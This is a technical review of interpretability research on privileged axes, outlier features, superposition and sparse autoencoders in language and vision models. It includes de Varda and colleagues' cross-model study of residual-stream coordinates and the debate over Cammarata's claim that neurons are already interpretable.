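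Restoring ordinary attention under OrthoAdam also raised kurtosis, to 323. In ordinary attention, a head's weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to read tends to attend to the first token. The modified function lets the weights add up to less than 1. In a longer training run with OrthoAdam and ordinary attention, kurtosis was 446 at the first token but averaged only 20 at the others, so most of the remaining outliers were probably linked to this attention to the first token.

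*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) tested SOAP, an optimizer that runs Adam in coordinates derived from the gradients. In a 125-million-parameter model, switching from Adam to SOAP lowered the paper's version of kurtosis from 43.6 to 5.1 and also improved the model's predictions. This version has its minimum, 1, when all coordinates are equally active, so the numbers aren't comparable with those of Kaul and colleagues.

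They also found fewer outliers with a larger ε and with smaller learning rates. The effect of ε fits the explanation based on separate scaling, because when ε is much larger than √v̂, every parameter's update has nearly the same denominator and Adam behaves like gradient descent with momentum.

But He and colleagues could also suppress most outliers while keeping Adam, by removing the normalization layers and making other changes to keep training stable. In models with 7 billion parameters, peak kurtosis was then below 10, compared with more than 600 in the standard design. They still found outliers when they simplified normalization instead of removing it, as did Elhage and colleagues, who removed only the parts that depend on the axes. He and colleagues suggest that extreme outliers come from the combination of normalization and an optimizer that scales each parameter separately.

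Results with Muon also suggest that Adam is not the only cause. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Excess kurtosis was 1,819 with Adam and still 1,575 with Muon. It fell to 0.04 only when they also used a single gain for all coordinates and added learned matrices that mix the coordinates after the word embeddings and before the final output. Adam still trained the embeddings after the switch to Muon, but a model trained with Muon throughout had an excess kurtosis of 361. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) rightly cautions that the optimizer's contribution to the final result must be separated from the architecture's.

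The experiments show that Adam's separate scaling of each parameter's update can produce outliers in a model whose architecture has no preferred axes in the residual stream. In ordinary language models, attention, normalization and the separate gains on each coordinate also affect how large the outliers become.

### Special axes without shared tuning

Outliers within one model don't imply that its axes recur in another. Suppose two models each have one very large stream coordinate, which responds to punctuation in one model and to a token's position in the other. The models could have identical kurtosis even though these two coordinates are uncorrelated. Conversely, two models that share 1,000 uncorrelated, normally distributed coordinates would match perfectly, but each would have a kurtosis of 3.

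The symmetry does allow a prediction about models trained with plain gradient descent. Suppose W is a matrix that reads from the stream, and G is its gradient. If a second run starts with the stream rotated by Q, its matrix is WQᵀ and its gradient is GQᵀ. One step gives

WQᵀ − ηGQᵀ = (W − ηG)Qᵀ,

so the two runs still differ only by the rotation. The same holds for the writing matrices and for every later step. If the starting weights are independent draws from a normal distribution, the rotated start is exactly as likely as the original one. Every rotated version of a trained model is then as likely as the model itself. Provided that normalization uses a single gain and no mean subtraction, the native axes of two such models can't match better on average than randomly rotated ones.

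Basis privilege in the stream can therefore be positive only if something breaks the symmetry, such as Adam or separate gains. De Varda and colleagues found that stream coordinates recur across language models, but broken symmetry alone doesn't explain this. Adam's update rule makes the coordinate axes different from other directions but doesn't determine which features end up on them.

Something else must lead separate runs to put similar features on their axes. The training text is a plausible cause, because it gives the runs similar features to learn, with similar frequencies. Adam might then favour the same features, or the same mixtures of them, as axes. None of the optimizer experiments tested this, because they measured outliers within single models and did not compare tuning across seeds.

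Chance can also determine which coordinate becomes special. A forum post, *finding the uncertainty vector in gpt2 scale transformers*, traces the unusual behaviour of coordinate 275 in a model about the size of GPT-2 to a small variation in the starting weights. In another run, a different coordinate might take the same role. The matching score would still pair the two, since it ignores the order of the units. But if the variation also influenced what the coordinate came to represent, the other run might not contain a match.

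To test Adam's role in recurrence, researchers could train two versions of Elhage and colleagues' model with one shared rotation, each from a different seed and each with its own random rotation. If recurrence depends on the coordinates in which Adam updates the weights, the two models' axes should match in the coordinates where the blocks work, but no better than chance in the stream itself. Researchers could also train pairs with OrthoAdam or gradient descent, using a single gain for all coordinates, to see whether the match disappears along with the outliers.

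## Residual-stream coordinates across twelve language models

De Varda and colleagues rotated the residual streams of 12 language models to test whether one model's stream coordinates have counterparts in another. They conclude that the coordinates are *partially canonical*, meaning that a model's native axes match other systems better than random mixtures do, but usually much less well than the best rotation a search can find. Between models, the advantage over random mixtures is only about 0.02 in correlation, but it appeared in every pair they compared.

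### Twelve models and 627 sentences

The models come from six families: GPT-2 (four sizes from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters), LLaMA-3.2 (1 and 3 billion), Gemma-3 (1 billion), Qwen-3 (0.6 billion), Pythia (160 million) and Mamba (130, 370 and 790 million). Mamba is a state-space model, which updates a running summary of the text instead of using attention, but its blocks add their outputs to a residual stream as a transformer's do. The researchers included a second Pythia-160M, trained from another seed, as an extra comparison.

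All the models processed the same 627 English sentences from an earlier brain-imaging study. De Varda and colleagues recorded the residual stream after each block and averaged every coordinate over the tokens of a sentence, so each coordinate's tuning curve is a list of 627 numbers. They used the matching score from the rotation test, choosing partners on 60% of the sentences, validating on 20% and computing the final score on the remaining 20%. Each rotated score is an average over ten random rotations.

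They compared each model's coordinates with those of other language models, with brain activity in people reading the same sentences, and with linguistic features such as whether a sentence is grammatical. The first two comparisons test whether axes recur in another system, and the third tests what the axes represent.

### Agreement between models

De Varda and colleagues paired the reference model, Pythia-160M, with each of the other 11 models and with its own second seed, rotated each member of each pair in turn, and averaged the results. The average score was 0.27 in the native basis and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The basis privilege was 0.021, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.027, and it was positive in all 12 pairs. A coordinate's best native partner accounts for about 7% of its variance, and its best rotated partner for about 6%.

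The two Pythia-160M seeds had the highest match score of any pair, 0.30, but their score fell about as much under rotation as other pairs' scores did. Two models with the same architecture and training data probably arrange sentences more similarly, which raises the score for random mixtures of coordinates as much as for native coordinates. Their higher score is therefore not evidence that they share more axes. A shared architecture also can't explain why native coordinates match better than rotated ones, since this happens with models from different families too.

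The effect was also almost the same throughout the network. It was 0.022 a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, and 0.020 at the last block.

All 12 differences are positive, which is unlikely to be chance. The p-value is about 0.0005, the smallest that the researchers' test can produce with 12 pairs. But the test treats the pairs as independent, although every pair contains Pythia-160M and four contain a GPT-2 model. If Pythia-160M had unusual axes, they could influence all 12 results. A separate analysis of Pythia models during training found a positive basis privilege at four other sizes, which reduces this concern.

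The average also doesn't show how many coordinates recur. It would be the same if every coordinate matched 0.021 better in the native basis, or if 5% of coordinates matched at 0.67 instead of 0.25 and the rest gained nothing. In the second case, a few coordinates would have close counterparts in other models, much like the universal MLP neurons in GPT-2. Outliers made up 2% to 5% of the coordinates in a typical layer of the model that Elhage and colleagues studied, so they could produce most of the effect if they had similar tuning in different models. Calculating the basis privilege separately for outlier and ordinary coordinates would show whether they do produce it.

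### Brain activity and linguistic features

The brain data came from nine people who read the sentences in an MRI scanner, in two experiments with 384 and 243 sentences. De Varda and colleagues used voxels in the *language network*, a set of frontal and temporal regions that respond more to sentences than to lists of invented words. They kept the 273 voxels per person with the most consistent responses. For each voxel, they looked for the single coordinate in a language model that best predicted it, and tested the prediction on held-out passages.

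Random rotation lowered the average score by 17% in the larger experiment (from 0.065 to 0.054) and by 27% in the smaller one (from 0.071 to 0.052). Alignment fell for all 12 models in both experiments.

These scores are low partly because the scans are noisy. A voxel's responses to the same sentences in two sessions correlated at about 0.09 in the larger experiment and 0.13 in the smaller one. Even with three sessions averaged, a perfect prediction of the underlying response would correlate with the measured one at only about 0.5. The best single coordinate still falls far short of that, so although some coordinates resemble voxels more than random mixtures do, none follows a voxel closely.

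For the linguistic features, de Varda and colleagues used three sets of paired items and two sets of ratings. The Wug items are invented words with a correct or incorrect ending. The BLiMP items are grammatical and ungrammatical sentences that test 12 kinds of grammatical rule. The hypernymy items place a word in a correct or incorrect category, such as listing caterpillars as insects or as gems. The ratings cover 13,372 words. One set measures how strongly people experience each word's meaning through six senses, including sensations inside the body, and the other measures how pleasant, exciting and controllable they find it.

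| Feature set | Basis privilege | Models with a positive value | Score after optimal rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wug (word endings) | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.68 |
| BLiMP (grammar) | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 |
| Hypernymy (categories) | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.59 |
| Sensory ratings | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.60 |
| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |

The effect was less uniform here than between models, and three of the 12 models showed no advantage for the emotional ratings. Within BLiMP, the basis privilege ranged from 0.003 to 0.045 and was statistically significant for eight of the 12 rules. It seemed larger for rules about word forms, such as agreement and irregular verbs, than for purely structural rules, such as which noun a pronoun can refer to.

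### Why random mixtures match so well

De Varda and colleagues' rotated baseline is 0.25, about twice what random mixtures of 768 uncorrelated coordinates would reach. Relatively few components must therefore account for much of the variation the models share. For example, random axes would match at about 0.25 if all 768 coordinates in both models were mixtures of the same 170 equally strong components.

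The choice of stimuli probably contributes. Averaging over a sentence blurs what is specific to each word and preserves what the words have in common, such as topic and style. The sentences also came from passages of three or four sentences on the same subject. De Varda and colleagues held out whole passages in the brain analysis, but they split individual sentences at random in the comparison between models. Most held-out sentences therefore had neighbors from the same passage in the training set, so a match based on topic would carry over to the held-out sentences. This can raise both the native and rotated scores.

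*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) also describes the residual stream as *anisotropic*, meaning that the vectors for randomly chosen tokens tend to point in similar directions. A shared component can raise the matching score if its strength varies from sentence to sentence, but not if it is constant, because correlation ignores the average of each tuning curve.

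Shared components raise the baseline, so a difference of 0.021 could mean either that recurrence is weak or that it is stronger but partly hidden by those components. Removing the strongest shared components from both models before the rotation would help show which is the case.

Some first and last tokens have very large activations, which other researchers call *massive activations*. These had also inflated the scores until de Varda and colleagues excluded those tokens. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) traces massive activations to three coordinates in each of the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models it examines. The largest value that *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports for Pythia-410M is 17,536, at the first token.

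These values depend little on a sentence's content. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that in Qwen3-4B, a token with a massive activation has nearly the same vector whatever the input. But the token's effect on the sentence average shrinks as the sentence gets longer. If it adds 3,000 to one coordinate, it raises that coordinate's average by 300 in a sentence of 10 tokens and by 150 in a sentence of 20. The coordinate's tuning curve then mostly reflects sentence length, and it will almost perfectly match the curve of a similar coordinate in another model, whatever else the models have learned.

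A rotation could make the distortion worse. With 768 coordinates, it would spread the value of 3,000 across the axes, giving a typical axis about 108. That still adds 11 to the short sentence's average and 5 to the long one's. If the other tokens have values of around 1, nearly every rotated axis would measure sentence length, while most native coordinates would still carry other information. The rotated score would fall, making the basis privilege look too large. Putting all coordinates on the same scale before rotating would prevent this, but the few native coordinates that track length would still match too well.

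Excluding tokens at the start and end of a sentence may not remove every massive activation. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found them in some models at commas and at words such as "and" and "of", which can occur in the middle of a sentence. It is unclear whether any of the 12 models have massive activations at such tokens in these sentences.

### The gap between native and optimal axes

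The optimal rotation scored higher than the native basis for all 12 models on every target. A rotation can point one axis in any direction, so for a single linguistic feature, its best possible score is the correlation between the feature and the best weighted sum of all the coordinates. A large gap between the rotated and native scores means that much of the information about the feature is spread over several coordinates.

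Since a different rotation might suit each feature, de Varda and colleagues also searched for one rotation for all 16 feature tasks. Its scores were within 0.015 of those from the separate rotations. But the tasks involve only 23 labels and ratings in total, and each model has hundreds of axes or more, which is more than enough to give each label or rating its own axis. Matching all the coordinates of another model is much more demanding.

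The gap was smaller for the brain data. When the researchers used all the voxels in the language network, the average scores were as follows.

| Experiment | Random rotation | Native basis | Optimal rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 384 sentences | 0.037 | 0.044 | 0.057 |
| 243 sentences | 0.036 | 0.047 | 0.067 |

In both experiments, the native basis scores about a third of the way from random to optimal. "Partially canonical" is a less informative description, because it covers any score between those two.

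Apart from sampling error in the held-out data, the optimal scores are a lower bound on the true ceiling, because a search can miss the best rotation. De Varda and colleagues' search started at the native basis and took 50 small steps. Judging from the step sizes, it could probably turn each axis by no more than about 40 degrees in a model with 768 coordinates, while a random rotation typically turns an axis by nearly 90. The search could also settle on a rotation that small changes can't improve, even if a very different one is better. And with only about 376 training sentences in the comparison between models, a rotation could fit accidental patterns that don't carry over to the held-out sentences.

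These problems all tend to make the gap look too small, so the conclusion that native axes are far from optimal is fairly safe. A small gap is weaker evidence that they are nearly optimal, because the search may have stopped too soon.

### Fewer coordinates to read

De Varda and colleagues also tested whether the native basis makes linguistic features easier to read from a few coordinates. They used ridge regression, which predicts a feature from a weighted sum of all the coordinates and penalizes the sum of the squared weights. Rotation changes how the weights are distributed over the axes, but not the penalty or the predictions.

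They measured this distribution by its excess kurtosis. For example, if ten of 768 weights have a size of 10 and the rest come from a standard normal distribution, those ten make up 57% of the total squared weight, and the excess kurtosis is about 22. After a random rotation, it would be about zero.

In every model, the native readout weights had higher kurtosis than the rotated ones, both for the paired items and for the ratings. Before fitting the readouts, the researchers gave all coordinates the same variance, so large activations alone can't explain the difference.

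They suggest that sparse readouts reduce interference. Features that a model represents at the same time may interfere less with each other if they occupy different coordinates, and learning one task may disturb others less if it changes different weights. But a model with a separate coordinate for every feature would soon run out of coordinates. The partial alignment could be a compromise between keeping features apart and fitting them all in.

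The experiment supports only the first step of this argument, that information is concentrated on some coordinates. The effect on interference remains untested. De Varda and colleagues fitted the readouts themselves, so the model's later layers may obtain the same information in another way. Each model could also have sparse readouts without sharing axes with another model, as is true of sparse circuits of MLP neurons.

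### Basis privilege during training

To find out when the effect develops, de Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models at 29 points in training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and the two models in each pair differed only in their seed and data order.

Before training, the average basis privilege was 0.003, not significantly different from zero. By the last checkpoint, at 143,000 steps, it had reached 0.014, with a 95% interval from 0.010 to 0.018. It rose at all five model sizes, mostly after step 30,000, and was still rising at the end. Models trained for longer might therefore have a larger basis privilege, though the experiment can't show how much larger.

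At the four larger sizes, the raw matching score peaked between steps 500 and 2,000, fell, and then partly recovered, in both the native and the rotated basis. In the two largest models, a rotation-invariant measure of similarity rose throughout training, so the models' overall geometry was becoming more alike even while their individual coordinates matched less well. A researcher who tracked only the raw score could conclude that recurring axes appear early and then fade, when their advantage over random mixtures was growing.

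The low starting value shows that the architecture alone does little to align the coordinates of two models, but some of its effects depend on training. An untrained transformer already has nonlinearities in its MLPs and often a separate gain for each stream coordinate, but these have not yet influenced what the weights learn. The growth in basis privilege could therefore come from the optimizer, from the architecture's influence on learning, or from both.

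### Tuning inherited from MLP neurons

Yamins and Nayebi's theorem covers MLP neurons but not stream coordinates. De Varda and colleagues propose that the coordinates may inherit their tuning from those neurons. Each neuron writes to the stream through a separate output weight for each coordinate. If Adam's separate scaling of each weight's update makes a few of these weights much larger than the rest, some coordinates could get most of their input from a few neurons. If those neurons have counterparts in another model, the coordinates could have counterparts too.

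Similar neurons in two models would make a pair of coordinates correlate strongly only if each neuron accounted for a large share of its coordinate's variance. Suppose that one neuron accounts for half the variance of a coordinate in each model, and that the two neurons correlate at 0.8. If everything else in the coordinates is unrelated, the coordinates correlate at 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4. If each neuron accounts for only 10% of the variance, the correlation is 0.08, far below the 0.25 that random mixtures reach. Attention heads and many layers of MLPs all write to the same coordinates, so a single neuron may rarely account for a large share of the variance. Outlier coordinates are the most likely exceptions.

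Mamba showed the same pattern as the transformers, although it has no separate MLP blocks. This result doesn't rule out inheritance, because Mamba also applies nonlinearities to individual channels inside its blocks before writing to the stream. Those channels could serve the same function as MLP neurons.

Adam's role in this explanation remains untested. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream* (Caples and Neuhaus, 2024), the comparison of optimizers on children's stories, mentions early evidence that features learned by sparse autoencoders line up with the outlier coordinates. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), which follows outliers through training, also supports the view that the optimizer causes them. But neither paper tests whether Adam gives separately trained models similar tuning.

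De Varda and colleagues suggest checking whether the best-matched stream coordinates depend on MLP neurons that also recur across models. Researchers could identify the neurons that contribute most to a matched pair of coordinates, compare their tuning, and then remove their contributions. If the coordinates match mainly because they inherit tuning from these neurons, the basis privilege should then largely disappear.

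### Why vision networks show a stronger effect

In sensory cortex and convolutional networks, Khosla and colleagues found native axes much closer to the optimal rotation. De Varda and colleagues suggest that language may require more reuse of the same units. A language model's hidden state has to support word forms, grammar, meaning and reasoning at once, which could favor mixed tuning over a separate axis for each feature. They cite evidence that the same regions of the human language network respond to both word meaning and syntax.

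The contrast could instead come from where researchers measured. In convolutional networks, a nonlinearity is applied separately to most units, but this isn't true of the coordinates of a language model's residual stream. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* attributes the usefulness of particular axes in image classifiers to such nonlinearities. Earlier tests of residual-stream coordinates in vision transformers also found no privileged axes. If that result holds up, networks that process images can lack privileged axes in the residual stream too.

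Other evidence fits this explanation less well. Robinson and Bonner found specialized units in vision transformers at layer outputs with no nonlinearity of their own, although they did not test whether these units recur. In GPT-2, a nonlinearity acts on each MLP neuron, yet only a small share of these neurons have close counterparts in models trained from other seeds, as one would expect if language itself favors mixed tuning.

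A study could distinguish between the two explanations by measuring MLP neurons and stream coordinates in both language models and vision transformers, using the same matching score. If the place of measurement matters most, MLP neurons should have a larger basis privilege than stream coordinates in both kinds of model. Language models should have a smaller basis privilege than vision transformers in both places if the demands of language matter most.

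## Features that match when units do not

When units match poorly across seeds, the networks may have learned different things, or the same things spread differently over their units. If one network is a rotated copy of the other, the best rotation makes their units match. Superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units, can hide shared features more thoroughly. No basis gives every feature its own axis, so even the best rotation leaves features mixed.

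In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues produced this effect in a small network that had to store five features in two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

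Features with overlapping directions interfere with each other, since one active feature looks like weak activity in others. Sparse features are rarely active at the same time, which limits the interference, and a ReLU can remove small errors. With overlap, a network could represent many more features, because a space with n dimensions fits only n perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones.

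### Three features in two units

Suppose three independent features have equal variance and are each rarely active. Network A represents them with two units, as directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Network B rotates all three directions by 45 degrees. Network C represents feature 1 with one unit and features 2 and 3 as opposite directions along the other. The table shows the responses of the two units in each network when a single feature is active with a strength of 1.

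| Active feature | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 | 1, 0 |
| 2 | −0.50, 0.87 | −0.97, 0.26 | 0, 1 |
| 3 | −0.50, −0.87 | 0.26, −0.97 | 0, −1 |

A later layer can read feature 1 from network A by measuring the activity along that feature's direction and applying a ReLU. The result is 1 when only feature 1 is active. When only feature 2 or only feature 3 is active, the measurement is −0.5, which the ReLU sets to zero. The same method works for every feature in all three networks, so the recovered features match perfectly as long as only one is active at a time. If features 1 and 2 are both active in network A, the method gives 0.5 for each instead of 1. If all three are equally active, both units are at zero, the same as when no feature is active.

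The tuning curves agree much less well. Each unit in A has a correlation of only 0.71 with its best match in B, the lowest value that rotating two units can produce. B is a rotated copy of A, so a search over rotations would find the match. C is not a rotated copy of A, because the patterns for features 2 and 3 are 1.73 apart in A and 2 apart in C, and rotation preserves distances. Yet A's units correlate better with their best matches in C, at 0.82 and 1, than with those in B.

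Networks A and C also do not meet the condition for Yamins and Nayebi's theorem. The three patterns add up to zero in A but not in C, so no affine map turns one network's activity into the other's for every combination of features. Networks that pack features differently can therefore have unmatched units without contradicting the theorem.

Rotation-invariant measures have a related problem. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) prove that several common ones depend on the angles between feature directions as well as on which features the networks have. One such measure is linear centered kernel alignment, and their formula for it gives A and C a score of 0.84 instead of 1. If two networks each pack the same 1,000 features into 100 units along random directions, the expected score is only about 0.1. In simulations, greater compression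 sometimes made pairs that shared all their features score lower than pairs that shared only some.

Mixed tuning in a unit doesn't prove superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a unit also responds to several features if the features are perpendicular to each other but don't line up with the units. The rotated units w1 and w2 from the first example do this, with two features in two units. Superposition doesn't guarantee a poor match between networks either. Two networks that pack the same features at the same angles have identical tuning curves, so superposition explains poor matches only if different seeds produce different packings.

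### Replacing units with learned features

Researchers try to undo superposition with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network trained on another network's activations. Its encoder turns each activation pattern into a longer list of numbers, called *latents*, of which only a few are nonzero. Its decoder rebuilds the pattern by adding up one learned direction for each active latent. In the TopK version, the encoder keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero. Ideally, each latent corresponds to one feature.

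*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) uses these latents to test whether units match less well when networks pack features into them differently. It first calculates how large the effect could be. A unit that represents one feature has a correlation of 1/√3, or 0.58, with a unit that mixes that feature equally with two others. If one network pairs features 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, while another pairs 2 with 3 and 4 with 5, matched units share one of their two features and have a correlation of 0.5. Recovering all the features exactly from both networks would raise the correlation to 1.

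Longon and colleagues then trained pairs of toy models, with different seeds, to store 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Each feature was active 10% of the time. The weights of such a model show directly how it stores each feature, and comparing them confirmed that the seeds had produced different packings. For the features that both models had stored, almost every neuron's mix of features correlated at less than 0.5 with its best match in the other model.

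Next, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 64 latents on each model and compared latents instead of neurons, using the soft matching of Khosla and Williams. The score rose sharply for the models with 16 and 32 neurons. At 32 neurons, both models stored nearly all the features, and the score approached 1. The score fell for the models with 8 neurons, probably because the two seeds had stored few of the same features, and latents can't match on a feature that only one model stored.

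Longon and colleagues tested full-sized networks by training two ResNet50s and two vision transformers on ImageNet from different seeds. They compared each pair at a middle and a deep layer, using 50,000 images. In the transformers, latents matched better than units at both layers, with a larger gain in the deep one. In the ResNets, latents matched better than units in the deep layer but worse in the middle one. Longon and colleagues suggest that deeper layers represent more complex and rarer features, which are easier to pack together. They also suggest that the middle layer of a ResNet may have little superposition to undo, in which case the autoencoder's errors outweigh its benefits.

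The gains show that the networks share more than a comparison of their units can detect, but they don't establish that superposition is the reason. Rotating a network's activity has little effect on the latents a sparse autoencoder can learn, because the autoencoder can rotate its own weights to compensate. Suppose two networks without superposition each have 1,000 sparse features in 1,000 units, and one network's axes are at a random angle to the other's. The units would match at about 0.11, as in the earlier example, but a good autoencoder would find features that match almost perfectly. This matters most for the transformers, where the units were coordinates of an MLP block's output, to which no nonlinearity applies. The result for the deep ResNet layer is better evidence, because its activity was recorded just before a ReLU, which favors particular axes. Comparing the gain from latents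 with the gain from an optimal rotation would help separate the effect of superposition from that of rotation.

Longon and colleagues also used linear regression to predict one network's original units from the other network's latents, which generally worked better than predicting them from units. Using latents also improved predictions of activity in the human visual cortex, by 13.9% for a ResNet50 and 3.5% for a vision transformer in one person, with similar results in three others. But when latents were on both sides of the regression, the scores were lower than for units in every case except the largest toy models. The researchers suspect that the errors of the two autoencoders add up.

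Liu and colleagues found a similar gain between the vision models DINO and CLIP. In most comparisons, one model's latents predicted the other's activity better than its units did. However, they trained the autoencoders jointly to reconstruct both models' activity from each model's latents, so the training selected for latents that could predict the other model. They also acknowledge that visual neuroscience partly counters their assumption that models pack features into units differently, since similar tuning recurs across individuals and species. Some prominent features may reliably have dedicated neurons.

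### Autoencoders that disagree about one network

Replacing units with latents introduces a second source of randomness, because the autoencoder also starts from random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured its effect by training several autoencoders on a single language model. They trained two on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, each with 32,768 latents, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the seed for the starting weights.

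Each latent has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose looked for the best one-to-one pairing of latents, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. This threshold is demanding, because in 768 dimensions the best match to a given direction among 32,768 random ones would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.15.

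Only 42% of the latents were shared between the two autoencoders. For autoencoders with 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Both autoencoders in each pair were trained on activations from the same network, so differences between networks can't explain the mismatch.

Autoencoders trained from different seeds may learn different latents because a model has more features than an autoencoder has latents, so each run finds a different sample of them. Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders and found that about 35% of latents appeared in only one. If every feature were equally easy to find, that share would be only about 1%, because an overlap of 42% gives each latent a 58% chance of being absent from any one of the other eight. Some features must therefore be much easier to find than others, and many latents may be specific to a single run.

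One unshared latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, so the unshared latents were not all noise. On average, though, latents that recurred in more autoencoders had better descriptions. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder is a useful way to divide up a network's activity but doesn't give a complete list of the features the network uses.

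Latents overlapped less in larger autoencoders and in those with more latents active at once, and longer training increased the overlap. Autoencoders that used ReLU and a penalty on total activity had more overlap than TopK ones. Earlier studies reported that over 90% of latents recurred in GPT-2, but they used small ReLU autoencoders with this penalty.

Researchers have tried to make the latents more stable. According to Paulo and Belrose, Marks and colleagues improved TopK autoencoders by training two from different seeds and forcing them to agree. Fel and colleagues' archetypal autoencoder keeps the learned directions close to averages of real activation patterns, which reduces the seed's influence. More data and good performance may not be enough to make the latents stable, since *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that an autoencoder's functional behavior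 doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

If a researcher trains autoencoders on two networks to agree with each other, a high match partly reflects that training rather than similarity between the networks. A better approach is to train several autoencoders separately on each network and compare the overlap between networks with the overlap within one. If latents overlap by 35% between networks and 42% within each, most of the missing overlap comes from the autoencoders rather than the networks. An overlap of only 5% between networks would suggest a real difference between them.

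### The case against superposition

All this assumes that units are hard to interpret because networks pack unrelated features into them. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire who helped make the original case for superposition, now rejects that assumption. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, argues that researchers misread the early evidence. Most of that evidence came from InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier that they had studied neuron by neuron.

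Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes this to flaws in the architecture, which overloaded the later layers, and to weak tools for studying them. Cammarata then retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that have since become common, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. The result held across a 300-fold range of network sizes. Smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for all kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for specific kinds.

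The range of sizes matters because superposition predicts that a network with too few neurons will combine unrelated features, so small networks should do this the most. Cammarata reports that the networks merged related concepts instead.

The essay also reinterprets two famous examples. One was a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape they share. The other was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later layers to recover. Cammarata found that no later neuron reads that combination.

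For language models, Cammarata's evidence is more preliminary. Cammarata treats the positive and negative activations of a neuron as separate *poles*, because they can have different roles. In Qwen3-32B, an estimated 90% of poles have one main role, another 7% or so have two related roles, and 2–4% remain unexplained. An automated study that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found that only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model were interpretable. Cammarata explains much of the apparent mixing by *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron gradually comes to respond to related inputs during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it combined unrelated things.

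Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is a more technical companion study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token to a few of its many MLPs. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those MLPs to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either one role or one that mattered far more than the others. Given a short description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages that activated it from random text with 95% accuracy. Descriptions worked best for strong activations, which also had the most influence on the model.

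### Replies and rival evidence

Critics quoted in the news report on the essay questioned the essay's evidence and optimism. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put the share of the best models' inner workings that anyone understands at below 0.01%. Hilton's figure is about whole models, so it doesn't contradict the claim that most single neurons have one main job.

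Older evidence also comes from InceptionV1 itself, where *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers. This revealed curve detectors for orientations that no single neuron covered, and split some mixed neurons into simpler parts. Flaws that overload the late layers don't obviously explain mixing in the early ones. But the finding doesn't prove superposition, since an autoencoder can also split one broad neuron into several narrower latents.

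The most detailed published reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active on each token for the loss to rise by no more than the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Tigges and colleagues had also left out an MLP that is active for every token, and when it is included, their procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%. These results weaken the claim that a few neurons are enough to explain what a model does with a token. They provide little evidence about whether each neuron has a single function, which inneratom-ai plan to test separately.

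Shone and Dunlap (2026) make a narrower defense of neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, based on what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the name "John" both when the text is about who wrote the fourth Gospel and when it is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. The neuron responds to two unrelated subjects but has the same effect in both cases. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. A tuning curve records only when a unit responds, so the matching score can miss neurons that have the same effect in two networks but respond to different inputs.

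In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) takes a position between the two camps. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in MLP neurons, because interference everywhere would create too much noise. On this view, the low match that de Varda and colleagues found between residual stream coordinates is unsurprising, but the low share of recurring MLP neurons in GPT-2 needs another explanation.

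### What each view predicts across seeds

None of Cammarata's published percentages compare networks trained from different seeds. Even a neuron with one clear function may not recur in another network, because that network may divide the same concepts differently.

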